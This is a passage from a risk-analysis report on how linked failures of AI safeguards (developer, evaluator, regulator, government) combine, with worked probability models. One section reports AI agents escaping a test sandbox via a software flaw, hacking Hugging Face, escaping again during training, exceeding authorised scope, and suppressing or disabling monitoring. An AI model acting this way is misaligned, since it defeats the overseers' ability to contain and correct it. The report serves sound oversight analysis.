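| Developer | 5 days | 3 days | 1 day | 9 days | Constant monitoring of what the model does |
| Evaluator | 7 days | 12 days | 2 days | 21 days | Tests prepared before they are needed |
| Regulator | 30 days | 80 days | 10 days | 120 days | Power to issue a temporary order first and investigate afterwards |
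| Government | 9 days | 4 days | 1 day | 14 days | A direct line from the developer to emergency staff |

The breakdown shows which improvements would help in a fast crisis. If the developer noticed the danger in one day, its total would fall to five days, which fits into a week. The regulator would still need 40 days even if it decided instantly, so it can't help unless it also notices the danger and its orders take effect sooner.

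The assessor should give a source for each figure. Figures from a drill or a real emergency are better evidence than official targets. If the evaluator, the regulator and the government all learn of the danger from the developer, the time each takes to notice it includes the same delay, and the assessor should also record that link under information asymmetry.

The assessor should record competition in the developer's row, along with the exact clause, its version and its date. The assessor should also note any time the developer delayed a model even though a rival was close, or rushed one out because a rival had released first.

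The assessor should state the probability of a fast crisis once, above the table, because the crisis has the same speed for every row. If the assessor instead averages over fast and slow crises separately for each safeguard and then multiplies the averages, the result includes cases in which the same crisis is slow for the regulator and fast for the government.

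## Checking whether one failure strengthens the next response

Capture, information asymmetry and time pressure all make a second failure more likely once one safeguard has failed. But a failure can also alarm people, which makes a second one less likely. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash made the American regulator's mistake hard to miss, and authorities in China and Europe grounded the aircraft within two days. If one safeguard's failure makes the people running the others more careful, multiplying the separate probabilities overestimates the chance of joint failure.

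In the four-safeguard example, the developer and the evaluator each fail with probability 0.2, so the chance that both fail would be 0.04 if their failures were independent. Suppose the developer's mistakes usually become known and alert the evaluator, which then fails in only 10% of the cases where the developer fails. The chance that both fail is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, half the figure for independent failures. The evaluator's overall failure probability can still be 0.2 if it fails in 22.5% of the cases where the developer succeeds, perhaps because nothing has alerted it.

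Alarm over one AI incident can also strengthen the response to a later crisis. A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that could prompt stronger safeguards, might give the regulator new powers and lead the government to rehearse an emergency plan. Both would then be less likely to fail in the next crisis. For an estimator who doesn't know whether a warning shot will come first, it is another common cause affecting both institutions, not a source of negative dependence between them.

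Suppose the chance of a warning shot is one half, and each of the four safeguards fails with probability 0.1 after one and 0.3 without one. Each safeguard's average failure probability is still 0.2, but the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0041, more than twice the 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 for independent failures. The possibility of a warning shot still lowers the risk, which would be 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 if there were no chance of one.

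### What an alarm needs

A failure strengthens the next safeguard only if it meets four conditions, and each of them can be missing.

| Condition | Meaning | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable | The next safeguard can still respond | The scenario itself, if the first failure is already the catastrophe |
| Visible | The next safeguard learns of the failure | Information asymmetry: the developer keeps the incident quiet or hasn't noticed it |
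| Correctly attributed | People blame the right cause | Regulatory capture: officials accept the developer's story that a contractor or a careless user was at fault |
| Early enough | There is still time to act | Time pressure: the news arrives after the point of no return, or just before it |

In the cyberattack scenario, a few small attacks might come before the large ones. People would probably notice them if they disrupted daily life, as the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack did by causing fuel shortages in the United States. But people are used to cyberattacks, and a gradual increase might never alarm them. They might also blame a foreign enemy instead of the model, or conclude that they need more AI for defence. A government that bought AI defences might cope better with the next attack, but the dangerous model would still be on the market.

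### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. Working as agents, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service for storing software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face.

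According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold solutions to their test. The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

The breach was survivable, and it came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own part on 21 July. The Medicare portal breach, about a month earlier, had raised no alarm because it had gone unnoticed.

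OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble in its own systems. In May, agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Although OpenAI could see both events internally, neither led it to secure the sandbox in time.

### Which responses lasted

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", but Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for only two weeks. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped from its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

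OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model reached the "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

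A short pause isn't necessarily a failed response. OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring but had not verified its repairs to them.

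Hugging Face changed its own defences too. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* describes wider monitoring, tighter network controls and more frequent replacement of administrators' access tokens. These changes were still under way in November and don't depend on OpenAI.

OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, as measured by the company's own test, but the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that one model's good score is weak evidence of how the next will behave. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI also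 reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The outside response was slower and may last longer. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed his investigation by withholding details. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public. If both numbers are right, about two-thirds of the incidents couldn't have alarmed anyone who relied on public reports. No court has tested the allegations, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it attacked anyone.

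The two sides also disagree about the cause. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. A court order against OpenAI could fix much of the problem if Bonta is right, but if OpenAI is right, it would leave rivals' models unchanged. Both could be partly right, and a regulator accepting only one explanation might choose too narrow a remedy.

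National politics changed less. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had met "political intransigence in Washington", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The accord he signed with six companies two weeks later was voluntary. In early December, he still objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

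The November elections could change this, since Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

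The breach therefore seems to have led OpenAI to strengthen its precautions and brought in outside investigators within months, but it had not produced a binding federal rule by early December. An estimator could reasonably lower the chance that OpenAI misses another escape, but has much less reason so far to lower the chance that a federal regulator fails.

### The dispute over warning shots

A larger incident might have a larger effect. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that accidents could lead humanity to ban research into extremely powerful AI. Such a ban is one of the four layers in their model. An accident could persuade people who doubted the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by making the ability that caused it an obvious thing to ban.

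They think three features of an accident affect whether it leads to a ban. The first is size. Larger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to bring about a ban, unless they leave nobody to impose one. Second, it must be clear that AI caused the accident. Third, it must be hard to believe that a small change to the system would have prevented it, because otherwise people will make the change and carry on. The Hugging Face breach met the second condition but not the third, since OpenAI could repair its sandbox and retrain its models.

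The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, but cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that no lesson from a disaster has held back a technology for a thousand years, the timescale that interests them.

Grossi replies that a failed ban could make things worse. He imagines a warning shot after which funding for AI research disappears, but a powerful AI appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would understand it less well than if they had continued the research, so their oversight methods would be out of date. He adds, more speculatively, that such an AI might treat humanity as a threat because people had tried to prevent its existence.

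Suppose oversight would fail with probability 0.5 if nobody tried a ban, and 0.7 if a ban were tried and failed. If the ban succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that both layers fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, barely lower than the 0.5 without an attempt. These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the ban's design. Grossi's scenario assumes that the ban also stops safety research, but a ban could exempt it.

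In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that a useful warning will come. They think an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. A survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, developers might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

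Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Covid. Experts disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the two argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. That research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. They call the response to earlier signs of AI misbehaviour "a collective shrug".

The Hugging Face breach did prompt some action, which counts somewhat against their pessimism. But it also fits part of their argument, because OpenAI repaired the flaws, trained its next model to stay within bounds, and then had the same kind of trouble with a later model. They expect a warning shot to help mainly if people in government have already prepared a response, so an estimator should ask whether a bill or an emergency plan is ready before the incident happens.

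From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", in which experts estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe given that some earlier event had happened. One event was a warning shot involving "administrative disempowerment" rather than deaths or damage. The experts didn't expect this warning shot to reduce the risk, but only four to six of them forecast on each question, so one unusual answer could have changed the result.

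The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them about escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The more worried participants said such events would lower their estimates, because they expected society to respond. This group overlapped substantially with the experts in the first study, so the answers may differ because the two studies asked about different kinds of events. The difference may also be due to chance, since so few people answered the question about disempowerment.

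Forecasts like these combine two effects that an estimator should separate. A warning shot may lead people to strengthen the safeguards, which lowers the risk. It is also evidence that AI is more dangerous, or the institutions weaker, than the forecaster had thought, which raises their estimate of the risk. A forecaster who expects a strong response may therefore still give a higher estimate after a warning shot.

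In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave society less time to adapt.

### Two responses that lasted

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still sends teams to examine how plants are run. The companies had a strong reason to keep it going, because an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

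The institute shows that an alarm can lead to a permanent safeguard, even one that the industry runs itself. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the institute depends on the industry it inspects for money, but the whole industry pays for it, so no single plant can hire a more lenient inspector. AI developers also share an interest in preventing a disaster at a rival, but they compete much more directly than power companies in different regions do, and may be less willing to show each other their weaknesses.

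Cappelen and colleagues also cite Three Mile Island as evidence that accidents can hold back a technology. Grossi draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He suggests that when accidents cut funding for reactor research, they delayed safer designs, so today's plants still rely on older technology. Both effects could be real. An estimator who credits Three Mile Island with better inspections should also consider whether it made old reactors harder to replace.

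Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal, as a case of real learning from failure. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, made worse by a cabin full of pure oxygen. Fifteen of the next 16 missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't learn in the same way because nobody can yet trace a model's misbehaviour to a comparably specific cause. OpenAI could trace how a model escaped to a flaw in its sandbox, but finding out why the model tried to escape is much harder.

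### Deciding the sign for each pair

Most pairs of safeguards have reasons for both positive and negative dependence, so the assessor has to judge which is stronger. In an earlier example, the evaluator failed in 60% of the cases in which the developer did, because of what they shared. Suppose that figure applies when the evaluator doesn't learn of the developer's failure, and that the evaluator fails only 10% of the time when it does. If q is the chance that it learns in time, its conditional failure probability is

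0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q.

This equals the separate probability of 0.2 when q = 0.8, so the dependence is negative only if the evaluator learns of the failure in more than 80% of cases. At q = 0.5, the evaluator's conditional failure probability is 0.35, and the chance that both fail is 0.07. That is lower than the 0.12 expected without the alarm, but higher than the 0.04 obtained by assuming independence.

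How the first safeguard fails often determines whether anyone finds out. If an evaluator's tests miss a danger, the result looks the same as it would for a safe model. If a chief executive overrules the safety team, the team knows and might tell the regulator. If a regulator openly lacks the power to act, the government has a reason to prepare.

The table gives provisional signs for the cyberattack scenario.

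| First to fail | Next safeguard | What could raise the alarm | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Evaluator | A test incident that a victim or employee makes public | Positive while the evaluator relies on the developer's account |
| Developer | Regulator | Small attacks soon after release | Positive before the first attacks, possibly negative after them |
| Developer | Government | Damage that emergency staff can see for themselves | Negative in a slow crisis, positive if the crisis may be fast |
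| Evaluator | Regulator | Very little, if the tests missed the danger | Positive |
| Evaluator | Government | Very little until the attacks begin | Positive |
| Regulator | Government | A public admission that the regulator can't act | Negative if the government prepares, positive if both rely on the developer's advice |

To justify a negative sign, the assessor should be able to say who would raise the alarm, how it would reach the next safeguard, and what that safeguard could still do. A past case in which the same institutions responded to a similar failure is better evidence than a promise to respond. If the assessor can't say these things, an alarm is no reason to set the estimate below the independent product, and any links in the matrix are a reason to set it higher.

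An assessor who wrongly relies on an alarm can underestimate the danger by much more than one who wrongly ignores an alarm can overestimate it. If two safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.2, the chance that both fail is 0.04. The most extreme negative dependence lowers that chance to 0, while perfect positive dependence raises it to 0.2.

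## Calculating the joint probability when failures are linked

The probability that four safeguards all fail also lies between 0 and 0.2 if each has a 0.2 probability of failing. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.0016, near the bottom of that range. To locate the true figure, an assessor has to describe how the failures depend on one another, and some ways of doing this require much more knowledge than others.

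The first method below needs only the separate failure probabilities, and the last needs a description of the common cause. Each separate probability stays at 0.2 throughout, so the results differ only because of the dependence. The figures for dependence are illustrative.

### Fréchet bounds

Even an assessor who knows nothing about the links between safeguards can limit the chance of joint failure. If p₁ to pₙ are the separate failure probabilities of n safeguards, then

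max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These limits are called Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because the developer fails in every joint failure, so joint failure can't be more likely than the developer's failure alone. The same is true of the other three safeguards, so the upper bound is the smallest of the four separate probabilities.

The probability that at least one safeguard works can't exceed the sum of their four chances of working, which is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the lower bound on the probability that all four fail is 0. The lower bound is above 0 only when safeguards are very weak. If each failed with probability 0.9, the chances of working would add up to 0.4, so all four would fail with probability at least 0.6.

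*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) notes that Fréchet proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without information about dependence. Adding a fifth safeguard with a failure probability of 0.2 would leave the upper bound at 0.2, because the new safeguard might fail in exactly the same cases as the others.

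Knowing how some of the failures are related can narrow the range. If the developer and the evaluator fail together with probability 0.12, as in the earlier table of 1,000 scenarios, the probability that all four fail together is at most 0.12. If we instead know only that the government's failure is independent of whatever happens to the other three, the upper bound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Knowing that the dependence is positive raises the lower bound on the joint probability. For two safeguards, Ferson and colleagues give a range from the product of the two failure probabilities to the smaller one. For four, the lower bound rises to 0.0016 if each safeguard has at least a 0.2 probability of failing given that all the earlier ones have failed.

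Even when failures are positively correlated within every pair of safeguards, the probability that all four fail can be lower than it would be under independence. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios no safeguard fails in 500, exactly one fails in 200 and exactly two fail in 300, with the failures spread evenly across the safeguards and pairs. Each safeguard then fails in 200 scenarios, and each pair fails together in 50, compared with 40 under independence. But all four fail together in none, compared with an expected 1.6 under independence.

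*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes a general way to find such bounds when nobody can defend a particular model of dependence. The analyst keeps the separate probabilities fixed, treats the joint probabilities as unknown, and looks for the lowest and highest possible results. Four safeguards can work or fail in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each safeguard, the probabilities of the eight combinations in which it fails must add up to 0.2. A spreadsheet solver can find the extremes, and the analyst can add any further fact as another constraint.

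The bounds are a good place to start and a quick check on other people's arithmetic, since any estimate outside them is wrong. Anyone who claims a figure near the lower bound needs to explain why the dependence is so weak. The bounds can also settle a decision if the upper bound is acceptable or the lower bound is too high. In most cases, though, a range from 0 to 0.2 is too wide to help much.

Sometimes the upper bound is a reasonable estimate. Ferson and colleagues point out that when several components come from one vendor, or have had the same inspections and repairs, perfect dependence may be closer to the truth than independence. An assessor who finds that all four institutions rely on one report might start from 0.2 and look for reasons to go lower.

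### A chain of conditional judgements

An assessor who knows the institutions reasonably well can estimate each conditional failure probability directly, then multiply the estimates using the chain rule. The table shows this calculation for the cyberattack scenario with invented figures.

| Safeguard | Failures already assumed | Its failure probability | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
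| Developer | None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Evaluator | Developer | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Regulator | Developer and evaluator | 0.7 | 0.084 |
| Government | All of the other three | 0.4 | 0.034 |

The evaluator's failure probability is 0.6 because it relies on the developer's account of the model. The regulator's is slightly higher, at 0.7, because it reads reports from both the developer and the evaluator. The government's is lower, at 0.4, because its emergency staff can see the attacks for themselves. The probability that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0336, which is 21 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

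This method can account for alarm as well as common causes, and a critic can dispute one figure without rejecting the rest. However, errors in the figures multiply. If the three conditional figures are each 0.1 too high, the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018. If they are each 0.1 too low, the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.056, about three times as much.

Most people also find it hard to imagine a world in which three institutions have already failed, so they may fall back on the government's general record. Grossi found this mistake in the four-layer model. One remedy is to write a short account of how the first three failed before estimating the fourth. If a fast attack overwhelmed them all, the government's prospects look worse than if the regulator lacked legal powers.

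An assessor can check for inconsistent judgements by estimating the chain in another order, which should give the same joint probability. Suppose the assessor starts with the government at 0.2, then gives the regulator 0.4, the evaluator 0.5 and the developer 0.6, each on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. The product is 0.024 instead of the 0.0336 from the original order, so at least one figure needs to change.

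The other check compares the conditional probabilities with the separate ones. In the table, the regulator fails in 0.7 of the cases where the developer and the evaluator both fail, and those cases have a probability of 0.12. This accounts for 0.084 of the regulator's separate failure probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.116 comes from the other cases, which have a probability of 0.88, so the regulator must fail in about 13% of them. An assessor who thinks 13% is too low should raise the regulator's separate failure probability.

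### The THERP scale

Engineers who study nuclear power plants have a standard scale for assessors who can judge roughly how strongly two failures are linked but can't put a number on it. The scale is part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which estimates how often plant operators make mistakes. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), published as a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the method.

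THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Let p be the chance of failing a task when no earlier task has failed. Each level has a formula that uses p to calculate the chance of failing the task after the previous one has failed. The table applies the formulas to the four safeguards with p = 0.2.

| Level of dependence | Conditional failure probability | At p = 0.2 | Chance that all four fail |
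|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.20³ = 0.0016 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.24³ = 0.0028 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.314 | 0.2 × 0.314³ = 0.0062 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.60³ = 0.043 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 1.00³ = 0.2 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are weighted averages of p and 1. If *a* is the degree of dependence, the conditional failure probability is *a* + (1 − *a*) × p, where *a* is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. An assessor can therefore choose a value of *a* between the named levels.

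The level of dependence can also differ along the chain. If the evaluator depends heavily on the developer, the regulator moderately on the evaluator, and the government slightly on the regulator, the chance that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.314 × 0.24 = 0.009.

The names of the dependence levels can be misleading when the separate probabilities are small. Low dependence never gives a conditional failure probability below 1/20, however reliable the safeguard is on its own. With separate probabilities of 0.2, low dependence makes joint failure 1.7 times as likely as under independence. With separate probabilities of 0.01, each conditional probability is 0.0595, and joint failure is about 210 times as likely. People who claim that their safeguards are very reliable therefore have to show that the dependence is almost zero.

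THERP was made for operators performing one task after another, a setting quite different from institutional oversight of an AI developer. An operator who misreads a gauge may turn the wrong valve a minute later because of the same misunderstanding. A regulator and an evaluator have different staff and powers, and months may pass between their decisions. Yang and Park also report that the handbook gave no documented basis for its degrees of dependence and recommended revising them, but the field has used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have started to estimate the degrees from simulator experiments, but these also use plant operators' tasks.

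The formulas need care when applied to institutions because each depends only on the task immediately before. The regulator's estimated probability of failure therefore stays the same whether or not the developer failed earlier in the sequence. But if all the safeguards share a common cause of failure, each additional failure should make the assessor more pessimistic about the next safeguard.

Second, Yang and Park treat p as the probability of failure without any dependence, whereas a separate failure probability is an average that includes cases where something else has failed. Suppose the developer fails with probability 0.2, and the evaluator fails with probability 0.2 when the developer succeeds and 0.6 when it fails. The evaluator's average failure probability is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. For that average to be 0.2 with the 0.6 unchanged, the evaluator must fail with probability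 0.1 when the developer succeeds. The earlier table of 1,000 scenarios uses these figures, so it is an example of high dependence on the THERP scale.

The scale is useful for a first estimate or when several assessors need a common vocabulary. An assessor who calls a link "moderate" should still say what the link is, since the word alone doesn't explain why a regulator would repeat an evaluator's mistake.

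### The beta-factor model

Engineers often divide equipment failures into those that affect one component and those that affect a whole group. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failure probability comes from a common cause that disables every component in the group. The rest of its failures are independent. Ferson and colleagues note that common causes can often matter more in engineering practice than random hardware faults.

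Suppose 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause. The calculation has three steps:

- The common cause has probability c = β × p = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and all four safeguards fail when it occurs.
- In the other 98% of cases, each safeguard fails independently with probability q. To keep the separate probability at 0.2, q must be (0.2 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.184.
- The chance of joint failure is c + (1 − c) × q⁴ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0011 = 0.021.

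That is about 13 times the independent product, even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are unrelated to the common cause. Nearly all of the result comes from the first step. For this reason, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software company's reliability manual, the simplest version of the model ignores the chance of several independent failures at once. That version gives 0.02.

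Even if β were only 1%, the chance of joint failure would be about 0.0035, more than twice the 0.0016 calculated by assuming independence. An assessor who uses 0.0016 is therefore assuming that fewer than one in a hundred failures at each institution come from a cause that makes all four fail.

The model is easy to use because it needs only one new figure, but it assumes that a common cause makes the whole group fail. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that it therefore ignores cases where several components fail together but others keep working. The same manual describes an alternative, the alpha model, which gives separate probabilities to exactly two components failing together, exactly three, and so on. The alpha model suits an equipment maker with failure records better than someone estimating AI risk, who would have to guess several figures instead of one.

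An assessor can partly avoid the problem by choosing the group carefully. Suppose a misleading safety report would cause the developer, the evaluator and the regulator to fail, but the government has its own way of detecting attacks. If the same 10% share applies to the first three, they all fail with probability 0.026. If the government fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance that all four fail is 0.026 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005, about a quarter of the figure with all four in the group.

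The beta-factor model fits causes that leave almost no chance of success, such as an attack that becomes irreversible before anyone could respond. It fits weak regulatory capture less well, because such capture doesn't make failure certain.

### An explicit common cause

A common cause can make failure much more likely without making it certain. Suppose institutions are in one of two states. In the bad state, which has probability 0.1, each safeguard has a 0.9 probability of failing. The assessor might use the bad state to represent a specific cause, such as a crisis faster than anyone planned for, or a general worry that institutions of every kind are poor at handling AI.

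In the ordinary state, which has a probability of 0.9, each safeguard must fail with probability 0.122 to keep its separate probability at 0.2:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 = 0.2.

If the failures are independent once the state is fixed, the assessor can multiply them within each state and then average the results:

0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.122⁴ = 0.0656 + 0.0002 = 0.066.

This is about 41 times the independent product, and 99.7% of it comes from the bad state. The earlier example of fast and slow crises used the same method with different failure probabilities for each institution and happened to give almost the same result.

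More generally, if the bad state has probability b and each safeguard fails with probability f in that state and g otherwise, then

P(all n fail) = b × fⁿ + (1 − b) × gⁿ, where g = (p − b × f)/(1 − b).

The product b × f can't be greater than p, because p includes the failures that happen in the bad state. The chance of joint failure is very sensitive to f. If each safeguard failed with probability 0.5 in the bad state instead of 0.9, g would be 0.167 and that chance would fall from 0.066 to 0.007. A cause that weakens four institutions is therefore much less dangerous than an equally likely one that nearly disables them.

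The conditional failure probabilities rise because every failure is evidence that the bad state has occurred.

| Safeguards already known to have failed | Probability of the bad state | Failure probability of the next safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Nearly 1 | 0.90 |

For example, after the developer fails, the probability of the bad state rises to (0.1 × 0.9)/0.2 = 0.45. The evaluator's failure probability is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.122 = 0.47. Multiplying the first four entries in the last column gives 0.066 again, apart from rounding. This calculation is the chain rule, with conditional probabilities that follow from the common cause.

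The last row shows that a fifth safeguard of the same kind would help little. It would fail in 90% of the cases where the other four failed, so adding it would reduce the chance of joint failure by only about a tenth, from 0.066 to 0.059. If failures were independent, it would reduce that chance by four fifths, from 0.0016 to 0.00032.

A fifth safeguard that the bad state didn't affect would still cut the chance of joint failure by 80%, from 0.066 to 0.013. Making the bad state half as likely, without changing how often safeguards fail in either state, would roughly halve it. Anyone adding a safeguard should therefore first check whether the bad state would affect it.

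This method works best when the assessor can describe the common cause and imagine how each institution would perform under it. Each safeguard can have its own value of f. If the cause is so vague that its probability and its effects are both guesses, the result will look more exact than it is, and the assessor should try several values.

### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

It might seem simpler to describe the dependence between safeguards with a correlation coefficient, a number that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for safeguards that always fail together. For two safeguards with the same separate probability p, the correlation is

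ρ = (P(both fail) − p²)/(p × (1 − p)).

In the two-state example, two given safeguards both fail with probability 0.0944, so their correlation is (0.0944 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.34.

For two safeguards, an assessor can calculate the chance that both fail from their separate failure probabilities and the correlation between them. This isn't enough for three or more safeguards, because the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often a third safeguard fails when two already have.

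*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) studies the same problem for loans, where a bank wants to know how many borrowers might default together. One model it discusses, the beta-binomial model, replaces the two states with a continuous range of conditions. Each condition has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, unrelated to the beta factor). Failures are independent under any one condition.

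The model has two parameters, a and b, and the assessor can choose them to match the separate probability and the chance that two safeguards both fail:

a/(a + b) = 0.2 and a × (a + 1)/((a + b) × (a + b + 1)) = 0.0944.

The solution is a = 0.388 and b = 1.551. The conditional failure probabilities are then a/(a + b), (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) and so on, which gives

0.200 × 0.472 × 0.606 × 0.686 = 0.039.

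The two-state example has the same separate failure probabilities and the same correlation as the beta-binomial model, but gives a joint probability of 0.066. The first two conditional probabilities are the same in both models. The third and fourth are 0.61 and 0.69 in the beta-binomial model, compared with 0.79 and 0.88 in the two-state one. Even complete information about single safeguards and pairs of safeguards would not be enough to tell which model was right.

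A correlation of 0.34 can come from a common cause that is frequent but fairly mild, or from one that is rare but severe. The table shows four sets of assumptions with the same individual failure probability and pairwise correlation.

| What links the safeguards | Chance that two given safeguards fail | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.42, each fails at 0.47; otherwise none fails | 0.094 | 0.021 |
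| A continuous range of conditions (beta-binomial) | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| With probability 0.1, each fails at 0.9; otherwise each fails at 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| With probability 0.078, all fail; otherwise each fails at 0.132 | 0.094 | 0.079 |

The first and last rows are the extremes for models in which, in any given state, all safeguards have the same failure probability and fail independently. Without those restrictions, the range is wider. The chance that all four fail together could be 0, even if three often failed together, as long as the fourth always worked in those cases. It could be as high as 0.094 if all four failed whenever any two did.

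The difference grows with larger groups. Fontana and colleagues considered 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of 1/6 with each of the others. They asked how many defaults a bank should prepare for to be 99% sure of not seeing more. The answer ranged from 2 to 55 depending on the form of the dependence, and the beta model gave 29. Four institutions are a much smaller group, but borrowers default often enough to give a bank some data, which someone assessing AI risk lacks.

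Credit analysts have long known about the problem. *A nonparametric urn-based approach to interacting failing systems* (2010) argues that credit models often oversimplify joint defaults by summarising them with linear correlation.

Even for two safeguards, a correlation needs checking because, as Ferson and colleagues point out, some values are impossible when the safeguards' failure probabilities differ. Suppose the developer fails with probability 0.05 and the government with probability 0.2. A correlation of 0.8 would imply that both fail with probability 0.08, which is more than the probability that the developer fails at all. The highest possible correlation is about 0.46.

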